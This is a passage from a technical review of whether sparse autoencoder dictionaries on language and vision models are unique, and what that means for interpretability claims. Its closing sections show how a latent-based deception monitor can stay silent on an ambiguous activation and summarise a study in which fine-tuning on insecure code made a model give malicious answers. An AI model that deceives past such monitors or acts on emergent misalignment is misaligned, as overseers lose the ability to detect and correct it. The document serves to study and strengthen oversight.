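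Strict hierarchies, which violate sufficient richness, are a milder and probably more common problem. Shi and colleagues describe in more detail the latent for words starting with S that did not activate on "short", which has its own latent. The S latent came from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and had an F1 score of 0.81 against a linear classifier for such words. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the atom for "short". The activation therefore contained the broader concept, but the SAE had merged it into the atom for the narrower one, as Dorrell's condition predicts.

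Across many SAEs tested on first-letter tasks, the average rate of such absorption reached about 0.35. That figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and it covers only spelling. In vision, ImageNet's categories come from a hierarchy of nouns, so its labels include nested concepts. But an SAE's latents can't settle whether a vision model gives "dog" and "Labrador" separate directions.

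### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts vary along a curve or a surface. Shi and colleagues review experiments that found days of the week and months arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of a layer's activation that lies in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and nobody tested whether it uses the circles.

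Many different sparse dictionaries can represent the same circle. Three unit-length atoms spaced 120 degrees apart in its plane are enough, because every point on the circle is a nonnegative combination of at most two of them, however the three are rotated. Larger sets also work, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, each active on its own arc. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients is generally lower with more evenly spaced atoms. On a unit circle, the coefficients total 2 halfway between two of the three atoms, whereas with 24 atoms the total never exceeds 1.01. But if the data cover the circle evenly, the average penalty is the same for every rotation of the atoms.

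Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary that contains them has a spark of at most 3 and fails the spark condition for every k above 1. At k = 40, Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not apply to a dictionary that represents even one circular concept with three atoms in a plane. Conditions that apply only to supports that occur in the data are less strict, but they also fail if two of those supports together contain all three atoms.

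The number of dimensions in a concept can be ambiguous. If the data contain only seven points, one for each day, and each point can use only one atom, the dictionary with one atom per day is unique. But it represents the days as seven separate concepts and leaves out their circular order. Shi and colleagues also report a competing explanation for the circle of months, that a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a few dimensions. The same circle could therefore be one two-dimensional concept or twelve one-dimensional ones.

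Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent such shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They first used prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as temperature, age or color, and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation from one value of a concept to another changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the geometry has some effect on behavior. They then trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and analyzed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

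An SAE can represent a curved concept compactly, with a fixed group of atoms that spans the concept's subspace. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized sparse decoder does this when the dictionary contains d atoms that span the concept's d-dimensional subspace, the coherence is below 1/(2d − 1) and the reconstruction error is small enough. But when they added latents from trained SAEs one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupied. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, SAEs came closest to the compact solution when k was near 4, the true number of shapes in each activation. With larger k, they spread each shape over many redundant atoms.

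Bhalla and colleagues argue that several bases or tilings can represent the same shape equally well, and that separate training runs may disagree for this reason. The geometry supports this argument for a smooth shape such as the circle. It is unknown how much of the disagreement in real SAEs comes from curved concepts. Their experiments cover only language, although they cite other work that found smooth spatial structure in vision models.

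### Independence

Many concepts exclude one another. A token that refers to Monday, for example, normally doesn't refer to Tuesday. This can be hard to see in ordinary correlations. If two exclusive concepts each occur on 0.1 percent of tokens, their correlation is only −0.001. But they never occur together, whereas two independent concepts with the same frequencies would do so about 500 times in 500 million tokens.

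This may explain the results Bhalla and colleagues got when they compared five ways of grouping latents. For each of colors, days and temperature, they took the three most closely related latents. Neither the correlation between coefficients nor the cosine between atoms separated the three groups. The measures that separated them best were how often one latent is active when another is, and the direct interaction between each pair in a statistical model of which latents are active.

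SAE latents for different days of the week depend strongly on each other, which violates ICA's main assumption if each day counts as a source. If the day of the week is a single concept with a circular value, the dependence comes from splitting that concept and isn't evidence about whether separate concepts are independent. Similar dependence seems likely in images, where roads and cars tend to appear together, but a direct test would need to check whether concepts appear together more or less often than they would if they were independent.

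### Directions that change with the layer or context

CP decompositions across layers assume that a concept keeps its direction from one layer to the next. The SAE that Dorrell tested on GPT-2 reconstructed distant layers much worse than the layer it was trained on, but some of this loss may come from changes in activation length or in which concepts are present. Shi and colleagues report that many latents of one crosscoder have large decoder weights at most layers. This suggests that concepts persist across layers, but a crosscoder can give a latent a different direction at each layer, so the directions may still change.

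A concept's direction can also depend on its role in a sentence. In Zhang and McCoy's model, a word's contribution is a linear map applied to the product of a word vector and a role vector, so "chef" has one direction as a subject and another as an object. For sentences built from 77 occupations and five verbs, the model explained more than 90 percent of the variance in text-embedding models and more than 60 percent in the large language models. A fixed dictionary can represent the same structure, but it needs a separate atom for each combination of word and role, 159 for these sentences. Unrestricted text would require many more, and the dictionary wouldn't record which atoms belong to the same word.

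Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, go further and replace the single dictionary with many local ones. Their model divides the activations into up to 32,000 regions. Within a region, an activation is

x = μ + Wz + noise,

where μ is the region's center, W contains 10 local directions, and z has independent Gaussian entries. They trained the model on 100 million activations each from several layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One region in Llama covers movie genres, and its local directions separate fantasy, television series and detective stories.

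Yakowitz and Spragins proved in 1968 that a finite mixture of Gaussians determines the weight, mean and covariance of each component, up to order. If the activations followed such a mixture exactly, the centers would be unique, but the local directions would not, because any rotation of z has the same distribution. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret each region's subspace as a whole.

They compared the approach with SAEs by editing parts of an activation that should control a single attribute, such as the continent a place belongs to. On Gemma, their method scored 85.7 on continents, against 71.7 for SAEs. The centers alone did equally well on this task, but in a multiple-choice task, leaving out the local directions reduced the score from 80 to 39. The comparison may favor the local model, because they trained it on the benchmark's own training data and took the SAE scores from an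 earlier publication. Broad concepts also remain split across regions, with 61 percent of the 670 regions sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors. The results make local directions a serious alternative for language models, but they don't show that global directions are wrong.

### The assumptions compared

"Untested" in the table means that there seems to be no direct test on activations of that kind.

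| Assumption | Theorems that need it | How to test it | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative activations | Plain NMF | Find the smallest entry | Holds after ReLU; fails in residual streams and after GELU or SiLU | Holds after ReLU in convolutional networks; fails in most transformer layers |
| Exact sparse linear structure | Sparse dictionary recovery, including the isometry theorem, which allows only small errors | Measure the residual and try to predict its length | Fails at current error levels; the residual isn't plain noise | Fails at current error levels; structure of the residual untested |
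| Concepts that occur alone | Separable NMF; recovery when features rarely co-occur | Look for activations with only one component | Holds for token identity before the first layer of some models; fails at the end of a sentence | Untested |
| Varied supports | Dictionary recovery from few supports; isometry theorem | For each atom, find two activations that share only that atom | Fails for strict hierarchies, such as words and their first letters | Untested |
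| Varied coefficients | Dictionary recovery; isometry theorem | Check that codes with the same support are linearly independent | Fails for token and position vectors in GPT-2; otherwise untested | Fails for position vectors and the constant part of patch vectors; otherwise untested |
| One dimension per concept | All theorems that treat each atom as a concept | Compare the number of atoms a concept uses with the dimensions it occupies | Doubtful for days, months, years and colors | Smooth spatial structure reported; effect on uniqueness untested |
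| Independence | ICA | Compare how often concepts occur together with what independence predicts | Fails for latents that divide up one concept; otherwise untested | Untested |
| Same direction at every layer | CP decomposition across layers | Apply one layer's dictionary to other layers | Doubtful for distant layers of GPT-2 | Untested |
| Same direction in every context | All theorems about a single dictionary | Compare a concept's direction across roles or regions | Doubtful for words in different grammatical roles | Untested |

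## How far independently trained dictionaries agree

No theorem guarantees a unique dictionary for SAEs with the reconstruction errors of current models, but researchers can estimate statistical identifiability by comparing independent runs. Published figures include 30 percent of latents shared between runs and an average cosine similarity above 0.8, but these are different measures taken on different SAEs.

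### Matching atoms between runs

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs starts with pairing their latents. The simplest way is to pair each atom in one run with the atom in the other that has the highest cosine with it. Several atoms can then have the same match, so if one run learned three near-copies of a direction that the other learned once, all three would count as matched. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. The choice rarely matters in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports almost the same share of matched latents with both methods.

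How researchers summarize the cosines matters more. An average of 0.82 could mean that every atom is 35 degrees from its partner, or that 70 percent of the atoms are identical in both runs and the rest have a cosine of 0.4. Counting the pairs above a threshold separates these cases but requires choosing a threshold. The usual choice is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. At that angle, even the best multiple of one atom differs from the other atom by 71 percent of the second atom's length.

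Some evidence supports a threshold in this region. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model write explanations for matched latents and rate how similar the two explanations were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

Any measure also needs a comparison with chance. Among 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbor of a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.13, so accidental matches above 0.7 practically never happen, though they are common in low dimensions. In one synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on 20-dimensional data with 800 true atoms. The average absolute cosine between a latent and its matched true atom was 0.74, but a random direction would score about 0.67.

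In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculates this chance level from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines and reports agreement as a multiple of it. This baseline can be too low, because real atoms may lie in a small part of the space. If two random dictionaries with 4,096 atoms each lay in the same 20 dimensions, more than half of the atoms would by chance have a neighbor in the other dictionary with a cosine above 0.7.

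### Two studies of Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other run. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents, compared with 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

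Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted well where it would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete list of the model's features.

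Song and colleagues replied that much higher agreement is possible. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 20 on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and matched pairs of latents had an average cosine of 0.82. The average was 0.79 for SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The change of measure probably explains only part of the gap, because about 83 percent of the matched pairs on Pythia had a cosine above 0.58.

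The settings also differed. For each SAE design, Song and colleagues tried several levels of sparsity and reported the one with the highest agreement, which for TopK on Pythia was the smallest k they tried. They also used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, who had found that agreement falls as k or the number of latents grows. Both choices therefore favor a higher score. Training data can't explain the difference, since agreement rises with longer training and Song and colleagues used only 500 million tokens. Neither paper isolates the effects of sparsity, number of latents and layer well enough to show how much each contributes.

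The two papers also rank the designs differently. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients agree more than TopK SAEs, but in Song and colleagues' study the penalized SAEs had the lowest agreement score on Pythia, 0.47. A likely reason is that many of the latents in these SAEs were dead, meaning almost never active. Training hardly moves a dead latent's atom from its random starting direction, so the atom has no counterpart in the other dictionary and lowers the average. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of dead latents and the rate of duplicates alongside agreement between seeds, which would make this problem easier to spot.

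Rarely active latents agree less across independently trained dictionaries. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, the average cosine was 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. For a researcher relying on one latent, the average for latents of similar frequency is therefore more informative than the average over the whole dictionary.

Song and colleagues also offer a proof that TopK training can lead to a unique dictionary. It assumes that decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code. The encoder in the proof keeps the k largest dot products between the activation and the atoms. When the input is a single atom, the encoder keeps that atom's dot product with itself and with k − 1 others. The original code had only one nonzero entry, so the assumption requires the other k − 1 dot products to be zero.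 For k ≥ 2, every pair of atoms would have to be perpendicular, which is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary, so the support for high agreement comes from the experiments.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Comparing two training runs can show that an atom recurred once, but estimating how often it recurs takes more runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms and k = 64, and all were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For every atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

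The average atom reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs. 52 percent of atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The remaining 38 percent must have reappeared about 60 percent of the time on average. A single comparison run would identify most of the unstable atoms, but it couldn't separate the stable ones from this middle group.

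The shares depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity. JumpReLU, in the table, gives each latent its own learned threshold.

| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with coefficient penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
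| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose's findings on the effect of k and the consistency of penalized ReLU SAEs. Higher agreement usually comes with worse reconstruction, but JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable atoms. The unstable share varies even more with the model and layer. For TopK SAEs, it ranged from 0.5 percent at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents.

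Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable latents tend to describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable latents more often describe phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero and putting the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable latents are active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so each test removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This gave the unstable group about 1.6 times as many activations, yet removing it did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Both measures are averages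 over ordinary text, however, so removing a latent that matters a great deal on one token in 100,000 would barely change them.

### Unstable atoms in a shared subspace

If an atom from one run doesn't reappear in another, the second run may have missed that part of activation space or covered it with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second explanation is often right. They compared unstable atoms, which don't reappear, with an equal number of stable ones. They measured how many dimensions each group occupies using the effective rank, which counts directions in proportion to how much the atoms use them. The effective rank was about 498 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for the unstable atoms and 621 for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also accounted for other runs' unstable atoms nearly as well as for its own.

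Subspaces this large overlap heavily by chance, since a random 498-dimensional subspace contains on average 65 percent of any vector's squared length. More convincingly, a linear classifier trained to recognize one run's unstable atoms did almost equally well on another run's atoms, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labeling every atom unstable. Unstable atoms from different runs therefore come from the same region, even though they don't match one another. But a region of several hundred dimensions is far too large to name as a concept, so this doesn't yet give researchers a better unit to interpret.

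Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true atoms pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight atoms. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the general atoms almost perfectly, but the atoms in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Like the circular concepts described earlier, these atoms violate the spark condition.

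But rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If each run placed 20 atoms at random angles in the plane, almost every atom would have a neighbor within 46 degrees in the other run, so it would count as reappearing. So the learned atoms must be few, bunched together or partly outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their model shows one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

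### Unfinished training or several good solutions

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Runs can also disagree because training ended too early, even if the loss had already leveled off. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20, when atoms from different runs were no more alike than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to an average nearest-neighbor cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

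With enough training, agreement between dictionaries trained on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at very different dictionary widths. For 4,096 atoms in that model's 1,024 dimensions, this would be an average cosine of only about 0.5, so agreement can be well above chance without being close.

More training doesn't remove all of the disagreement either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable atoms fell at first and then leveled off at about 8 percent. They also pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief tuning, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE but had substantially fewer unstable atoms. Dictionaries that differ in many of their atoms can therefore fit about equally well, which suggests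 that at least some of the disagreement comes from runs reaching different good solutions.

### The size of the dictionary

Surplus latents can make runs disagree even when every run recovers the true atoms. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data that had 80 true atoms. The true atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their best-matching latents, but the average between runs was only 0.77. The between-run average includes each run's 80 surplus latents, whose directions the data do not determine. When SAEs have surplus latents, a low average between runs is therefore weaker evidence that they missed true atoms.

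Dictionaries of different sizes differ by more than the extra latents in the larger one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities of about 0.3.

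Leask and colleagues then added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one. Latents without a close counterpart generally improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Those with a counterpart generally made it worse, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. (For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4, so what counts as a new latent depends partly on the model.)

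Larger dictionaries combine concepts as well as splitting them. Suppose an image contains one of three shapes in one of three colors. A dictionary with six atoms can represent it with two active atoms, one for the shape and one for the color. A dictionary with nine atoms can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active atom. Both fit exactly, but a sparsity penalty favors the nine-atom dictionary.

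To look for such combinations in a real SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a first one. The second SAE approximated each of these atoms as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 atoms. For example, it broke the atom for Albert Einstein into atoms for science, famous people, Germany and a few other topics. These sums explained only 55 percent of the variance in the first SAE's atoms, but the second SAE's atoms closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

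The uniqueness theorems mostly compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms. Even if each size had a single best dictionary and every run found it, the list of concepts would still depend on the size the researcher chose.

### Agreement that comes from the method

As the first section showed, dictionaries can agree closely because a method returns the same wrong directions on every run. A milder problem in practice is that shared training settings can raise agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this explains part of the similarity that other researchers had found between SAEs at neighboring layers. The two largest comparisons above also kept the order of the training data fixed, so they measure only the effect of initialization.

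Liu found a temporary version of the same problem. Many training procedures reset dead latents so that they can become useful. In the arithmetic model, this raised agreement between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement then fell below the level reached without resetting. The temporary rise may have occurred because both runs reset latents toward the same badly reconstructed activations.

Some methods restrict the dictionary to make runs agree. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2 had an average matched cosine of only about 0.5 across seeds, lower than older factorization methods. Requiring every atom to lie in the convex hull of the activations raised agreement to about the level of the older methods. A relaxed version that lets atoms move slightly outside the hull also reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary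 SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from the approach on text.

For the three points from the first section, the convex hull is the line segment from (3, 1) to (1, 3). With two atoms and nonnegative codes, this constraint allows only D′, so every run would return D′ even if D had generated the data. Anchored atoms may still be useful because researchers can compare them across runs, but their agreement reflects the constraint as well as the data.

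### SAEs on random networks

Training an SAE on an untrained network is one way to see how much of the SAE's apparent success comes from the method. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replacing the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random ones. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the explanation to identify the tokens on which the latent was active. The scores on this task were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. When each occurrence of a token instead received a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

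The random networks still received real text, which is probably why their latents had sensible explanations. A linear map changes the atoms of a sparse combination but not its code, so random weight matrices can preserve the sparse structure of the text. Latents from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the explanation scores didn't reflect this difference.

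Heap and colleagues didn't measure agreement between runs on random networks, but Gerasimov and colleagues did for a random GPT-2, using the same SAE design and training procedure as before. The share of stable atoms fell sharply, and most atoms were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though many latents still had high explanation scores. The SAE method, GPT-2's architecture and the text therefore don't explain the agreement on the trained network by themselves.

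The agreement could still come from something simpler than shared concepts. Training also changes how unevenly the activations vary across directions, and strong variation along a few directions could be enough to lead different runs to similar atoms. A stricter control would be to train SAEs on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These samples contain no sparse structure beyond what the covariance implies, so any agreement between SAEs trained on them would have to come from the covariance and the training method.

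## Which alignment claims survive when the dictionary is not unique

Alignment researchers use SAE latents to explain misbehavior and to monitor models, even though independent training runs produce partly different dictionaries. Only some of their conclusions would hold regardless of which dictionary they had trained.

### The invariance test

The evidence supports a claim if the claim is true for every decomposition that meets the same constraints, such as the same m and k, and fits the same activations equally well. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly ask researchers to state which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart, because the evidence can establish only what those hypotheses have in common.

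A claim about only the network and its activations does not depend on which dictionary is chosen. If a theorem shows that the dictionary and codes are unique up to the order and scale of the atoms, then any claim that ignores order and scale does not depend on the choice either. Most claims about SAE latents refer to a decomposition and have no such theorem behind them. To check whether these claims hold across equally good dictionaries, a researcher has to decide how small a difference in loss counts as a tie, because two training runs never end with exactly equal losses.

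| Claim | What its truth depends on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding this direction changes behavior | The vector, its strength, the layer and the prompts | Yes |
| This latent predicts a behavior on held-out data | This SAE's encoder and the data | Yes, as a claim about this encoder |
| This subspace carries the information | The subspace and the data | Yes, for a fixed subspace |
| This latent is the model's concept of deception | The whole dictionary and how the network uses the direction | No |
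| No deception latent was active | The whole dictionary and the choice of code | No |
| This model has gained a feature that an earlier one lacked | The dictionaries for both models | No, although a change in a fixed measurement survives |

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement, given high-stakes uses such as steering and oversight. This requirement is stricter than necessary for steering with a known vector, but it is reasonable for an overseer who relies on a latent staying inactive.

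### Adding a vector and zeroing a latent

To steer a model with atom d, a researcher replaces the activation x with x + αd, where α is the strength. This formula includes no code and no other atom, so the same vector would have the same effect if it came from another dictionary or a random number generator.

Zeroing latent i subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation, and the coefficient zᵢ depends on how the encoder divides the activation among all the atoms. Suppose two dictionaries share the atom (1, 0), but the second atom is (0, 1) in one and (1, 1) in the other. The table compares the two dictionaries on the activation (3, 1).

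| | Second atom (0, 1) | Second atom (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Add twice the first atom | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Zero the first latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Project out the first atom | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Even when two dictionaries share an atom, zeroing its latent gives different results in each. By contrast, projecting out the atom removes the activation's whole component along it, so that edit depends only on the atom's direction. Some experiments also replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction when they zero a latent. This also removes the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the result includes the effect of that error.

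A successful steering experiment doesn't show that its direction is the only one that works. If a behavior depends only on the first coordinate of the activation, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) change it equally. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalize this point in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If small changes along some direction u don't affect the output, then v and v + u have the same effect to first order. But this requires a u that leaves the output unchanged on every prompt, and a real model may not have one.

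Their experiments are only weak evidence for the claim. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, they computed steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each. The trait scores barely changed, with an average effect size of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, but a vector of length one may be too small to matter. In another test, two steering vectors for sentiment had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar scores. Vectors that point in partly opposite directions should push the score in opposite directions, so perhaps neither had much effect.

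### Detectors, subspaces and concepts

After training, an SAE's encoder is a fixed function of the activation. If one of its latents predicts a behavior on new data, that remains true even if no other SAE has a similar latent.

The data must be new because researchers choose among so many latents. Suppose we rank ten misaligned models and ten ordinary ones by a latent unrelated to misalignment, so their order is random. The chance that all ten misaligned models rank highest is 1 in 184,756. With 2.1 million such latents, about 11 would separate the two groups perfectly by luck. The new data should also resemble the data on which people will use the detector. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers built on SAE latents fail when the distribution shifts.

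When a dictionary is not unique, a claim about a subspace can still hold even if claims about its individual atoms don't. For example, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can represent a circle of weekdays at any rotation, but they always span the same plane. The claim that this plane contains the day of the week is therefore true for all of these dictionaries, while the atom that stands for Tuesday, if any, depends on the rotation. Some groups of atoms span different subspaces when the dictionary is refit, so researchers have to check that the subspace stays the same. They also need a separate experiment to show that the network uses the information, because a classifier can decode a concept that plays no part in the network's computation.

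Different uses may require different degrees of uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues suggest that binary classification needs the representation to be identified only up to an invertible linear map, possibly with a shift, since such maps preserve linear separability. Steering may need the right subspace for each concept, and editing a single fact may need the individual components. They pose these requirements as a research question, and nobody has established how much uniqueness each task requires in practice.

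Calling a latent "the model's concept of deception" combines three claims: that the latent predicts deception, that the network uses the latent's direction when it deceives, and that no equally good decomposition divides the activations differently. Held-out prediction supports the first, and interventions can support the second. The third requires a uniqueness result, which standard SAEs lack at their current reconstruction errors. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant with such a result, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Even a unique dictionary wouldn't establish the second claim, because its atoms may not match the variables in the network's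 computation.

### When a monitor stays silent

The four atoms in three dimensions from an earlier section show why an inactive latent is poor evidence that the concept it is labeled with is absent. Suppose a researcher labels d₁ "deception" and sets a monitor to raise an alarm when its coefficient exceeds 0.5. The activation (0, 0, 2) equals both d₁ + d₂ and d₃ + d₄.

| Valid code for (0, 0, 2) | Coefficient of d₁ | Monitor |
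|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | alarm |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | silent |

Both codes have two active atoms and coefficients that sum to 2, so neither a limit of k = 2 nor a penalty on the coefficients favors one over the other. The claim "No deception latent was active" is therefore true under one code and false under the other, even though the activation is the same.

The researcher could instead compute the range of values the coefficient can take. For exact nonnegative codes, this takes two linear programs, one to minimize the coefficient and one to maximize it. For (0, 0, 2), the range is 0 to 1, so the monitor should report that the activation is ambiguous. For (1, 0, 3), which equals 2d₁ + d₂, the range is 1 to 2, so the alarm is correct for every nonnegative code, sparse or not. The problem stays convex with a reconstruction error allowed and the sum of the coefficients capped, so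 the method could work on a sample of real activations. However, the method covers only alternative codes in the same dictionary, and another dictionary might have no deception atom.

Large reconstruction errors make the ambiguity worse, especially for weakly active latents. Suppose the residual has length 0.41, the typical error of the TopK model on Pythia-160M, and is perpendicular to an atom with a coefficient of 0.04. Deleting that atom raises the error only to 0.412. Since the fit is almost as good without the atom, the reconstruction error hardly constrains whether a weak deception latent is active.

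A latent can also fail to activate when its concept is present because the dictionary has absorbed part of that concept into narrower latents, as happened with the latent for words starting with S. A deception latent might miss a kind of lie that has its own latent, with a label nobody thought to monitor. When an alarm does go off, a person can read the transcript and decide whether the model deceived anyone, whichever dictionary was used.

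### New features after training

Suppose fine-tuning a model moves an activation from (3, 1) to (2, 2). In a dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), both latents are active before and after. In a dictionary with atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3), the code changes from (1, 0) to (½, ½), so the second latent appears to be new. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so we can't tell from the data whether the model gained a feature.

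Training a separate SAE on each of two models can make latents look new when the model hasn't changed. By the criterion in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, 58 percent of the latents in a second SAE trained on the same model, Pythia-160M, would have looked new. A comparison of two models therefore needs several SAEs trained on the earlier model as a control, to show how many latents go unmatched without any change in the model.

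Applying one SAE to both the earlier and later models avoids mismatched dictionaries, so a researcher can correctly report that a latent's average coefficient rose. But an SAE trained on the earlier model may lack a direction that only the later model uses, so it could miss a new feature entirely.

### Latents linked to emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses a single SAE in this way to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents and k = 64 on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, or on insecure code.

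The researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test questions, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its atom made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results pass the invariance test because the researchers added multiples of a fixed vector.

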